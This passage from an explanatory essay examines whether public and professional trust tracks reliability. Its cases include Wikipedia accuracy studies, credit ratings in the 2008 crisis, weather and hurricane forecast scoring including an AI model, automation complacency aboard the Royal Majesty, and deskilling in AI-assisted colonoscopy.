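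Later researchers tested Wikipedia on single subjects, especially medicine, with mixed results. In 2008 Clauson and colleagues looked up 80 questions about drugs in Wikipedia and a professional database. They found answers to only 40% in Wikipedia, against 82.5% in the database, but no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers. In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared its articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found them 99.7% accurate and 84% complete. The same year, Hasty and colleagues checked its articles on ten of the most expensive medical conditions in the United States against published research and reported errors in nine. Someone using Wikipedia for medical questions therefore has reason to worry about what an article leaves out, and to trust its statements about a drug's chemistry more than its account of a disease.

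### Whether trust followed

By 2014 most British people trusted Wikipedia. YouGov's *More British people trust Wikipedia than trust the news* reported that 64% trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, compared with 61% for BBC journalists and 45% for journalists on "upmarket" newspapers. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, drew cheers at a conference when he announced that the British trusted it more than the news, according to Tech Xplore's *Britons trust Wikipedia 'more than the news'* (2014). But the lead over the BBC was too small to be meaningful, and the figures for journalists were from the previous autumn.

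The same poll asked directly about accuracy:

| Trust the information to be accurate | Britannica | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 38% | 7% |
| A great deal or a fair amount | 83% | 67% |

The order matches *Nature*'s results. The gap in strong trust looks too wide for a difference of one error per article, although a slight difference in expected accuracy can move many people from "a great deal" to "a fair amount". Britannica's 83% is harder to explain. The company had announced the end of its printed edition two years earlier, and few respondents can have used Britannica recently, so they were probably reporting its reputation.

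People were using Wikipedia before there was evidence of how reliable it was. Volunteers had written nearly a million articles in English by the time *Nature* tested any of them. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American internet users who consulted Wikipedia rose from 36% in early 2007 to 53% in 2010. Some professionals remained suspicious after the test. The history department at Middlebury College in Vermont barred students from citing Wikipedia in 2007, though many teachers would have objected to citing any encyclopaedia.

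No pollster seems to have asked the same question about Wikipedia's accuracy from its early years onwards, so it is unclear exactly when trust rose. Most likely, people began to rely on Wikipedia because it was free and came up first in search results, then found that it usually served them well, and so came to trust it. That experience gives readers only weak feedback, because someone who may catch a wrong release date for a film will probably not notice an error about lipids.

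### A few people check for everyone

Wikipedia is much easier to check than a printed encyclopaedia. Numbered citations link claims to their sources. The history page keeps almost every earlier version of an article and shows who changed what, and editors argue about the contents on a talk page. They also put banners on articles that lack sources or seem biased. These banners help with what the first section called discrimination, because readers can see which articles to trust less. Britannica's volumes had no such warning on their spines about the 666 old articles inside.

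Very few Wikipedia readers click on the citations. Piccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded every click on a reference in the English edition for a month. About one page view in 300 led to a click. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones.

Even readers who clicked a reference were often not checking the article's claims. People clicked references more on short, poor articles, which suggests that they were looking for information the article didn't have. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that words such as "obituary", "married" and "sex" in the description of a source strongly predicted a click. According to *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021), a link in the summary box at the top of an article was about thirty times as likely to be clicked as a link in the references.

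Wikipedia's defenders can reply that not every reader needs to check. The month's 4.5 billion page views produced 14.2 million clicks on references, or roughly 470,000 a day. If a small fraction of the readers who click find that a source does not support the article and correct the text, later readers get a better article without having to check it themselves.

How well this works depends on how many people read the page. Suppose one in a thousand readers who see a particular mistake recognises and corrects it. The mistake will last about two and a half hours on average on an article with 10,000 readers a day, and 100 days on one with ten, which is close to how long the false claims about Seigenthaler lasted. Most reading is of popular pages, so most of what people read on Wikipedia has had plenty of scrutiny. But a reader who has learned to trust Wikipedia from those pages will probably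 trust an obscure page too much.

Having many readers is not enough to get an encyclopaedia's errors corrected. Einbinder could find errors in Britannica but couldn't correct them. He needed several years and a 390-page book to tell the public about the Galileo error, and few of the families Britannica's salesmen visited can have read it. A Wikipedia editor can fix the same sentence in a minute, but needs a source good enough to settle the matter, which may be behind a paywall. The editor also needs some protection against people with an interest in the article, such as a company's publicists, who may be more persistent than a volunteer. And somebody has to think the work is worth doing unpaid.

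This arrangement can keep an encyclopaedia accurate even if most of its readers defer to it completely. Their trust will be at about the right level, but they will have done nothing to keep it there. If the volunteers gradually left, the articles would get worse and most readers would go on trusting them as before, like Paul in the first section, who kept expecting 95% accuracy from an adviser whose accuracy had fallen to 85%.

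### Readers who never see the page

Chatbots and AI search summaries now pass on much of what Wikipedia's volunteers write. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for social video, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the businesses that pay for fast, reliable access to its articles. This money can help pay for servers, but the foundation does not pay people to write or correct articles.

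Losing 8% of readers would do little harm by itself. In the example above, a mistake on the obscure page would last about 109 days instead of 100. A shortage of editors would be more serious. If half as many readers were willing to make corrections, the mistake would last 200 days. Editors also have more to do, because people have been submitting text written by chatbots, some of it with invented references. There was so much of it that in August 2025 the English edition adopted a rule letting administrators delete the most obvious cases without the usual week of discussion.

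A chatbot's answer normally comes without the warning banner, talk page or edit history of a Wikipedia article, and even if it links to the article, the reader has to go there to see them. Someone who notices a mistake in the answer can tell the chatbot, but the next person to ask may get the same mistake. On Wikipedia, a correction to the article is there for later readers too.

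## Credit ratings and weather forecasts: two kinds of published record

Credit-rating agencies and weather forecasters make predictions that can be checked against what happens, and both have published their results for decades. Trust has followed reliability much more closely for weather forecasts than for credit ratings, which suggests that a published record is not enough on its own. Until 2007, banks and regulators treated top-rated American mortgage securities as almost free of risk, and the agencies that rated them still dominate the business. Hurricane forecasters took about a year to add a new AI model to their standard methods, after comparing its errors with those of other models.

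### What a credit rating claims

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the scale used by S&P, one of the three big agencies, AAA is the top grade and D means default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk". An agency that rates one bond AAA and another A claims that the first is safer, but it doesn't give a probability that either will default. The agencies publish tables of past defaults in each grade, so anyone can check whether lower-rated bonds default more often. A single default can't prove a AAA rating wrong, because even very safe borrowers occasionally default.

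Top credit ratings also take a long time to test. Suppose investors think a AAA bond has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defaulting each year, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Someone who holds 100 such bonds for five years still has a 61% chance of seeing no defaults, assuming defaults are independent. A tenfold mistake about the weather is much easier to notice. Someone who thinks the daily chance of rain is 3% when it is really 30% will expect about one wet day a month and get about nine.

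Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals, but since about 1970 borrowers have paid instead. A bank putting together a mortgage security could ask several agencies what grade they expected to give it and hire the most generous one.

### How American rules came to require ratings

In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its net capital rule, which makes brokers keep enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. Only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" counted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff recognised S&P, Moody's and Fitch because people across the country already used their ratings. The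 SEC added four more agencies by 2000, but never defined the term or explained how an agency could qualify.

The SEC gave legal status to credit rating agencies that were already widely used, and that status made people use them more. Their authority resembled Weber's authority of office, but without an examination like the one required for a medical licence. The SEC's recognition did not depend on how an agency's past ratings had turned out.

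Other regulators followed, and from 2001 the capital rules for American banks made ratings especially valuable. A bank needed $4 of its own capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by such mortgages. With $100 million of capital, it could hold $2.5 billion of mortgages or $6.25 billion of the securities. A manager who doubted the AAA grade still had a strong reason to buy the securities.

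### The mortgage securities of 2006

A mortgage security pools thousands of home loans and divides the borrowers' payments into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche get their money first, so they lose nothing unless losses are big enough to wipe out everyone below them. Even a pool of risky loans can produce a very safe top tranche, as long as most of the loans don't go bad together, but a great many went bad together when house prices fell across the United States.

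Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crash, found in its final report that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade. It called the three big agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of mortgage and similar securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA.

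Many of the AAA tranches that were downgraded still repaid most or all of what they owed. But buyers of a AAA security expect it to stay close to AAA, and investors who had to sell in 2008 took heavy losses regardless of what the borrowers paid later.

The agencies' earlier record covered thousands of securities but gave little warning, because nearly all of them had done well thanks to rising house prices. Goldman argues that an expert who merely echoes another adds no evidence. Similarly, a thousand securities that depend on one housing market add far less evidence than a thousand separate successes would.

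*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that analysts at the rating agencies Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending and poor-quality loans in the years before the crash. Accurate ratings might have discouraged investors, slowed the flow of new securities and cut the agencies' profits. A weather forecaster's income rarely depends on what weather they predict.

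When the agencies did change their grades, they changed thousands at once. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 8,000 mortgage-related securities or warned that it might. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that investors who could hold only investment-grade assets had to sell whatever had lost that status. The rules that had kept these investors relying on the grades thus made them sell at the same time, which helped turn the correction into a panic.

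### What remained after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC dropped ratings from the net capital rule, and bank regulators told banks to do their own analysis before buying a bond. The act also created an office within the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year.

Another part of the act made the agencies legally liable, as experts, for ratings quoted in a prospectus, so they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Since SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, new issues stopped, and the SEC waived the requirement within days. The agencies may have trusted their own work and still refused, because even a careful forecaster would hesitate to risk lawsuits over honest mistakes. But the market still needed ratings,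 even when the agencies would not accept legal liability for them.

Borrowers still pay for most ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, but the SEC has never published such a ranking. The act's instruction to federal agencies did not reach insurers, which the states regulate, and ratings still help determine how much capital an insurer must hold. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that these include private ratings that only the borrower and a few investors can see. Outsiders therefore cannot check how accurate those ratings are. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements warned that ratings of private loans might be inflated.

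Some investors' own rules also require ratings from the big agencies. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes, according to an opinion piece in Open Banker. The piece estimates that similar restrictions at state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion.

Carrier Management reported that S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 98.8% of all ratings from recognised agencies at the end of 2007 and 96.5% five years later. In more recent SEC figures, cited by their small competitor Egan-Jones, S&P has 50% of the 2.11 million ratings outstanding, Moody's has 31.7%, and Fitch has most of the rest. These totals include many old ratings, so they are a poor guide to who wins new business. Smaller agencies have gained share in some markets.

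The evidence that institutions kept relying on ratings after their members stopped believing them is mostly indirect. The Senate's documents show doubts among the agencies' own analysts, but many buyers clearly believed the AAA ratings, including banks that kept billions of dollars of AAA-rated securities and lost heavily on them. Some continued use since 2008 may also be sensible, because ratings of ordinary companies and governments held up much better in the crisis than ratings of mortgage securities. An investor who trusts the former and distrusts the latter passes the test of discrimination.

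The capital rules support the more modest claim that banks could rely on ratings without believing them. A bank's capital requirement fell by the same $2.40 on each $100 whether or not its managers trusted the rating. A bank manager who stops believing a newspaper's share tips can ignore them, but losing faith in a rating does not change the bank's capital requirement.

### Scoring a chance of rain

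Only a series of probability forecasts can show how good a forecaster is, because a 30% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one. The forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster says, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score such forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

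B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1. Here is an invented week with three forecasters:

| Day | Weather | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error | Cleo's forecast | Cleo's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
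| Monday | Rain | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | 100% | 0 |
| Tuesday | Dry | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 | 0% | 0 |
| Wednesday | Dry | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 | 0% | 0 |
| Thursday | Rain | 70% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1 |
| Friday | Dry | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.054 | | 0.24 | | 0.20 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since he gave a 40% chance of rain every day and it rained on two of the five days. But his forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic, and he has the worst score. Cleo was right on four days, but her one confident mistake hurt her score more than all of Ana's hedging hurt Ana's. Five days are far too few to rank real forecasters, who make thousands of forecasts.

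The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is p and announces f, the score they should expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only if f equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they announce 30% and 0.25 if they announce 10%. Shading a probability therefore gives a forecaster a worse expected score, while a rating agency that shaded its grades might win a customer. The method works for any event with a clear outcome, and forecasting contests now score AI systems on world events in similar ways.

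Several times a day, the US National Hurricane Center estimates the chance that a patch of bad weather will become a tropical cyclone, and it later checks these estimates against what happened. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, did this for 664 Atlantic estimates from 2025. The estimates for the next two days were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day estimates, disturbances given a 10–30% chance became cyclones more often than forecast.

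### False alarms and missed tornadoes

Most people never see a Brier score and judge forecasts by their own experience. Tornado warnings are a hard test of this kind of trust, because no tornado follows roughly seven in ten American warnings. The National Weather Service counts these false alarms and the tornadoes it fails to warn about (Trainor, 2015). A high false-alarm ratio can be sensible, since a 30% chance of a tornado justifies spending half an hour in the basement. But people who have repeatedly taken shelter for nothing may stop doing so.

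Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region and compared their answers with the official record of warnings and tornadoes. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Their views of its accuracy partly reflected the errors where they lived, but also their knowledge and demographic background. The survey cannot rule out that trust also affects perceived accuracy, since people who like the weather service may remember fewer of its mistakes.

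Other surveys found even less connection between people's beliefs and the record. In one survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, respondents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not follow the actual ratio in their county. Trainor also found no link between the estimated and actual ratios, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. People there may respond to false alarms without keeping count, or those counties may differ in some other way.

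False alarms seem to increase tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. Tornadoes kill around 70 Americans in a typical year, so a national increase of that size might mean 8 to 20 more deaths. The national false-alarm ratio actually fell during the period, which reduced deaths by only 4–11%.

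LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A computerised adviser made recommendations, and the researchers varied how many were false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Giving them the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

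*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which probabilities also helped. People who saw the chance of a tornado understood the risk better, and trusted the forecast more, than people who saw only an outline of the warned area. This makes sense, because a plain warning looks wrong whenever no tornado comes, while people given a 30% forecast can expect that to happen seven times in ten. But people misunderstood some of the colour-coded maps.

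Ordinary people's trust in warnings therefore follows the record loosely at best. People often don't notice small improvements, and many could not say how accurate their local warnings are. Forecasters check the record far more closely.

### How forecasters came to rely on an AI model

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours, giving its position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season its staff work out where each storm really went and measure how far off every forecast was. They do the same for the computer models they consult, and compare models only on the same set of forecasts, so that no model looks good merely because it ran on easier storms. They also calculate each forecast's skill,

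skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a crude baseline that knows only how past storms moved and where the current one is heading. A forecast with half the baseline's error has a skill of 50%, and one with a larger error has negative skill.

The law plays a part here too, but it sets a target for accuracy. Under a 1993 act on government performance, the centre's two-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were supposed to be off by no more than 52 nautical miles on average. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the forecasts missed this target, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles.

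Google DeepMind's hurricane model, new that year, had learned patterns from decades of past weather, whereas most established models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. In *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross (2026), who had a small role in designing how Google presented the model to the public, writes that Google let outside experts run it on old storms before the season. The results were good enough for the centre to consider its forecasts alongside those of many other models, but Norcross adds that for most of the season nobody knew how much weight to give the model.

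The model gained credibility as the season went on. In October 2025, the DeepMind model kept predicting that Hurricane Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the highest category, which helped give the forecasters the confidence to predict the same. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the centre's science officer cautions against judging a tool by one success and says the traditional models did better in other cases.

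The season's scores, in average nautical miles of error, covered many more cases:

| 2025 | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind model | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Main US physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
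| Crude baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts had 18% less error than the official ones. Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight, which seems to understate it. The model's five-day forecasts were a little worse than the official ones in the Atlantic and 22% better in the eastern Pacific. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic but less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

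Forecasters then gave the model a larger role. One of their main tools for predicting a storm's path is a simple average of several models. By June 2026, the DeepMind model was one of six in that average and one of eight in a similar average for strength, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. Forecasters can give the DeepMind model more or less weight when they write the official forecast.

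Forecasters do not extend this trust to all AI models, or to everything one model predicts. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths better than the same centre's physics-based model but had no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Separate scores for path and strength let forecasters use the model's path forecasts and ignore its strength forecasts.

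The DeepMind model extended its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the official ones. Most of the evidence must come from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, as NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports.

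That hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start. The centre's own forecast of Isaias's strength was better.

A gap of up to 30% suggests that forecasters could have produced more accurate five-day paths by copying the model, and that they still rely on it too little. They hold back because the model can shift a storm's predicted path sharply from one run to the next, and officials deciding on an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. Local 10 explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September, the model had the smaller average error, but its predicted path jumped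 about while the official forecast moved steadily east.

The centre has changed its public advice more slowly than its methods. In its guide to the models, updated in June 2026, it still states that official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model. That was true for years, but by the centre's own figures it was false at most time ranges in 2025. Relying on the official forecast is still reasonable, because it is steadier and comes with warnings about wind and flooding, and most people have no practical way to compare models.

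Forecasters came to trust the DeepMind model without understanding how it reaches its answers. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". But they can judge the model by its results, as Goldman's novice judges a mechanic. They will have to keep updating their record of those results, because developers can update AI models within weeks or months, while traditional models get a new version at most once a year. The 2025 version of DeepMind's model generated 50 possible paths for each storm, and the 2026 version can generate 1,000. If a later version is worse, forecasters can begin to see this in its errors once the first storms have passed.

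## Automated controls: why people stop checking machines that work

Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators often check a machine less once it has worked well for a while, which psychologists call automation complacency. The operators may never have decided to trust the machine more, but they look at it less often, so they are less likely to see it go wrong. Hurricane forecasters measure the error of every forecast, even when a model has been right all season, but few people who work with automatic equipment keep such a record.

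### A simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions at a simple flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunction the system missed and step in.

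For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed about 33% of the malfunctions that the system missed, compared with about 82% for people with the changing system.

Average reliability was about the same in both conditions, and some people in the constant condition had a system that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. So a good record cannot be the whole reason they stopped checking, and the system's consistency seems to have mattered more. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people only watch the gauges, they caught nearly every malfunction, however reliable the system was. Participants were evidently able to check the system, but steering and managing fuel drew their attention away.

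Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that both experts and beginners show it, and that simple practice does not cure it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

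Some researchers think complacency doesn't fully explain why people miss a machine's errors. Alberdi and co-authors (2009) argue that people may instead miss errors because of how they make decisions under uncertainty, and that their use of a computer's help varies with the case, their skill and the computer's design. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may have carefully examined a very difficult image.

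### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The navigator had tested the instruments before departure and found them in perfect order. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

About an hour after the ship sailed, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading and ignores sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, and nobody noticed that it had switched.

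The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions. As a safeguard, it also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if the two positions were more than 200 metres apart. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly while the wind pushed the ship west. Like Goldman's second expert, who only repeats the first, the autopilot provided no independent check. The receiver was also marking its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot had not programmed it to read the mark.

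The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the positions from the same GPS receiver that fed the autopilot, so the chart agreed with the autopilot. The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the right position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

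At about 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a target on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he did not mention this when the master asked about the buoy.

The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which came from radio towers on the island of Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran aground on a shoal, 17 miles from where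 its officers thought it was.

Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. A shallow-water alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes earlier, but somebody had left it on the harbour setting, which in effect switched it off.

The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source. They had also learned from experience what a GPS failure looked like. When something blocked the satellite signals, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually went off, so they took a steady map and no alarm to mean that the GPS was working. Users of an AI adviser could make the same mistake if they have learned to spot its errors by a sign such as a dead link, and a new version makes errors without that sign.

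The second officer had been on board for less than six weeks and had never worked with such a system before, so his confidence in it can't have come from three and a half years of watching it work. He must have picked up much of that confidence from his colleagues. The NTSB also blamed the cruise line for poor training and found faults in the design and installation of the equipment. Officers had to walk to another room to see a warning in small type, so even conscientious officers would have missed it fairly often.

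### When a check is worth making

Calling people complacent implies that they should have checked the machine more often. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody can judge this without first working out how often they should have checked. Someone with other work to do should check a reliable machine only occasionally, so they will miss some of its failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible.

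A simple model shows when this is right. As before, r is the adviser's reliability, so the chance that an answer is wrong is 1 − r. Let c be the cost of checking an answer, q the chance that a check catches an error, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. A check is worth making when

(1 − r) × q × L > c.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a check takes $5 worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $200. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a check saves $16 on average and is worth making. At 95% it saves $8. At 99% it saves only $1.60, so checking loses $3.40 per answer on average. The two sides are equal when r is about 97%, so a sensible user stops checking above that level.

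By this reasoning, most people who no longer check their calculators are acting sensibly, but the officers of the Royal Majesty should have checked their GPS because the potential loss was much larger. If reading the Loran-C also cost $5 and caught 80% of errors, it was worth doing with $7 million at stake, even if the chance of a serious GPS error was only one in a million.

But users have to put their own estimate of r into the formula, and once they stop checking they have little to base it on. Say the adviser's reliability falls from 99% to 90% after an update. A check would now save $16, but a user who doesn't know about the fall thinks it would save only $1.60, and so still doesn't check. For as long as the mistake lasts, this user loses $11 more per answer than someone who checks every answer.

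People discover some errors without checking, because they often notice a $200 loss. But someone who misses a tax deduction on a chatbot's advice may never find out, and a user whose mistake harms somebody else may not either.

The formula also leaves out the value of a check as evidence about later answers. A user who checks one answer in twenty from the 99% adviser loses about 17 cents per answer on average, which may be a reasonable price for finding out when the adviser gets worse.

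### Why a decline is harder to see in a good adviser

How quickly spot checks reveal a decline depends on how good the adviser was to begin with. Suppose Ruth, the careful user from the first section, knows from long experience that her adviser gets 10% of answers wrong, and wants to find out whether that has doubled to 20%. Some bad runs will happen by chance, so she needs a rule for when to worry. She wants one that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the error rate hasn't changed, and detects the change 80% of the time if the rate has doubled.

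If she checks 70 answers, she can expect about 7 mistakes at the old rate and 14 at the new one. The actual count will vary by a few through chance, but a threshold of 11 or 12 mistakes will roughly meet both of her targets.

Now suppose the adviser normally gets only 1% of answers wrong. To tell that rate from 2%, Ruth again needs to check enough answers to expect about 8 mistakes at the old rate and 16 at the new one. But an adviser that is wrong once in a hundred answers takes about 790 answers to make 8 mistakes. The general formula for the number of checks is

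n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to her 5% and 80%.

If Ruth asks ten questions a day, this is how long she needs:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Checked answers needed | If she checks every answer | If she checks one in twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
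| 10% | 20% | about 70 | 1 week | 5 months |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 | 2 weeks | 10 months |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 | 11 weeks | over 4 years |

With the costs in the earlier example, it is worth her checking every answer from the first two advisers but not from the third. So she makes the fewest checks on the best adviser, although she needs the most checks for that one. The company would probably have replaced the model several times over four years.

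Doubling the error rate from 1% to 2% is also less serious, since it adds only $2 per answer to Ruth's expected losses. She would detect a larger decline much sooner. If reliability fell from 99% to 90%, she would usually need about 30 checked answers to notice, which is two months of checking one in twenty. Ruth cannot detect the smaller decline alone, but a thousand users could detect it in a day if each checked one answer and somebody collected the results.

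Machine operators face the same problem when, as Tan and colleagues put it, automation degrades silently. Nothing on the display shows that the system has become worse, so operators have to infer it from a few scattered errors while doing their jobs.

### Losing the skill to check

All these calculations depend on users keeping their skill at checking. A person who rarely does a task without help may get worse at it, and the best evidence on whether AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misses one.

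In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If the drop is real, about one patient in seventeen had an adenoma that the doctor missed but would have found a few months earlier.

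The study was not a randomised trial. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test.

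| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
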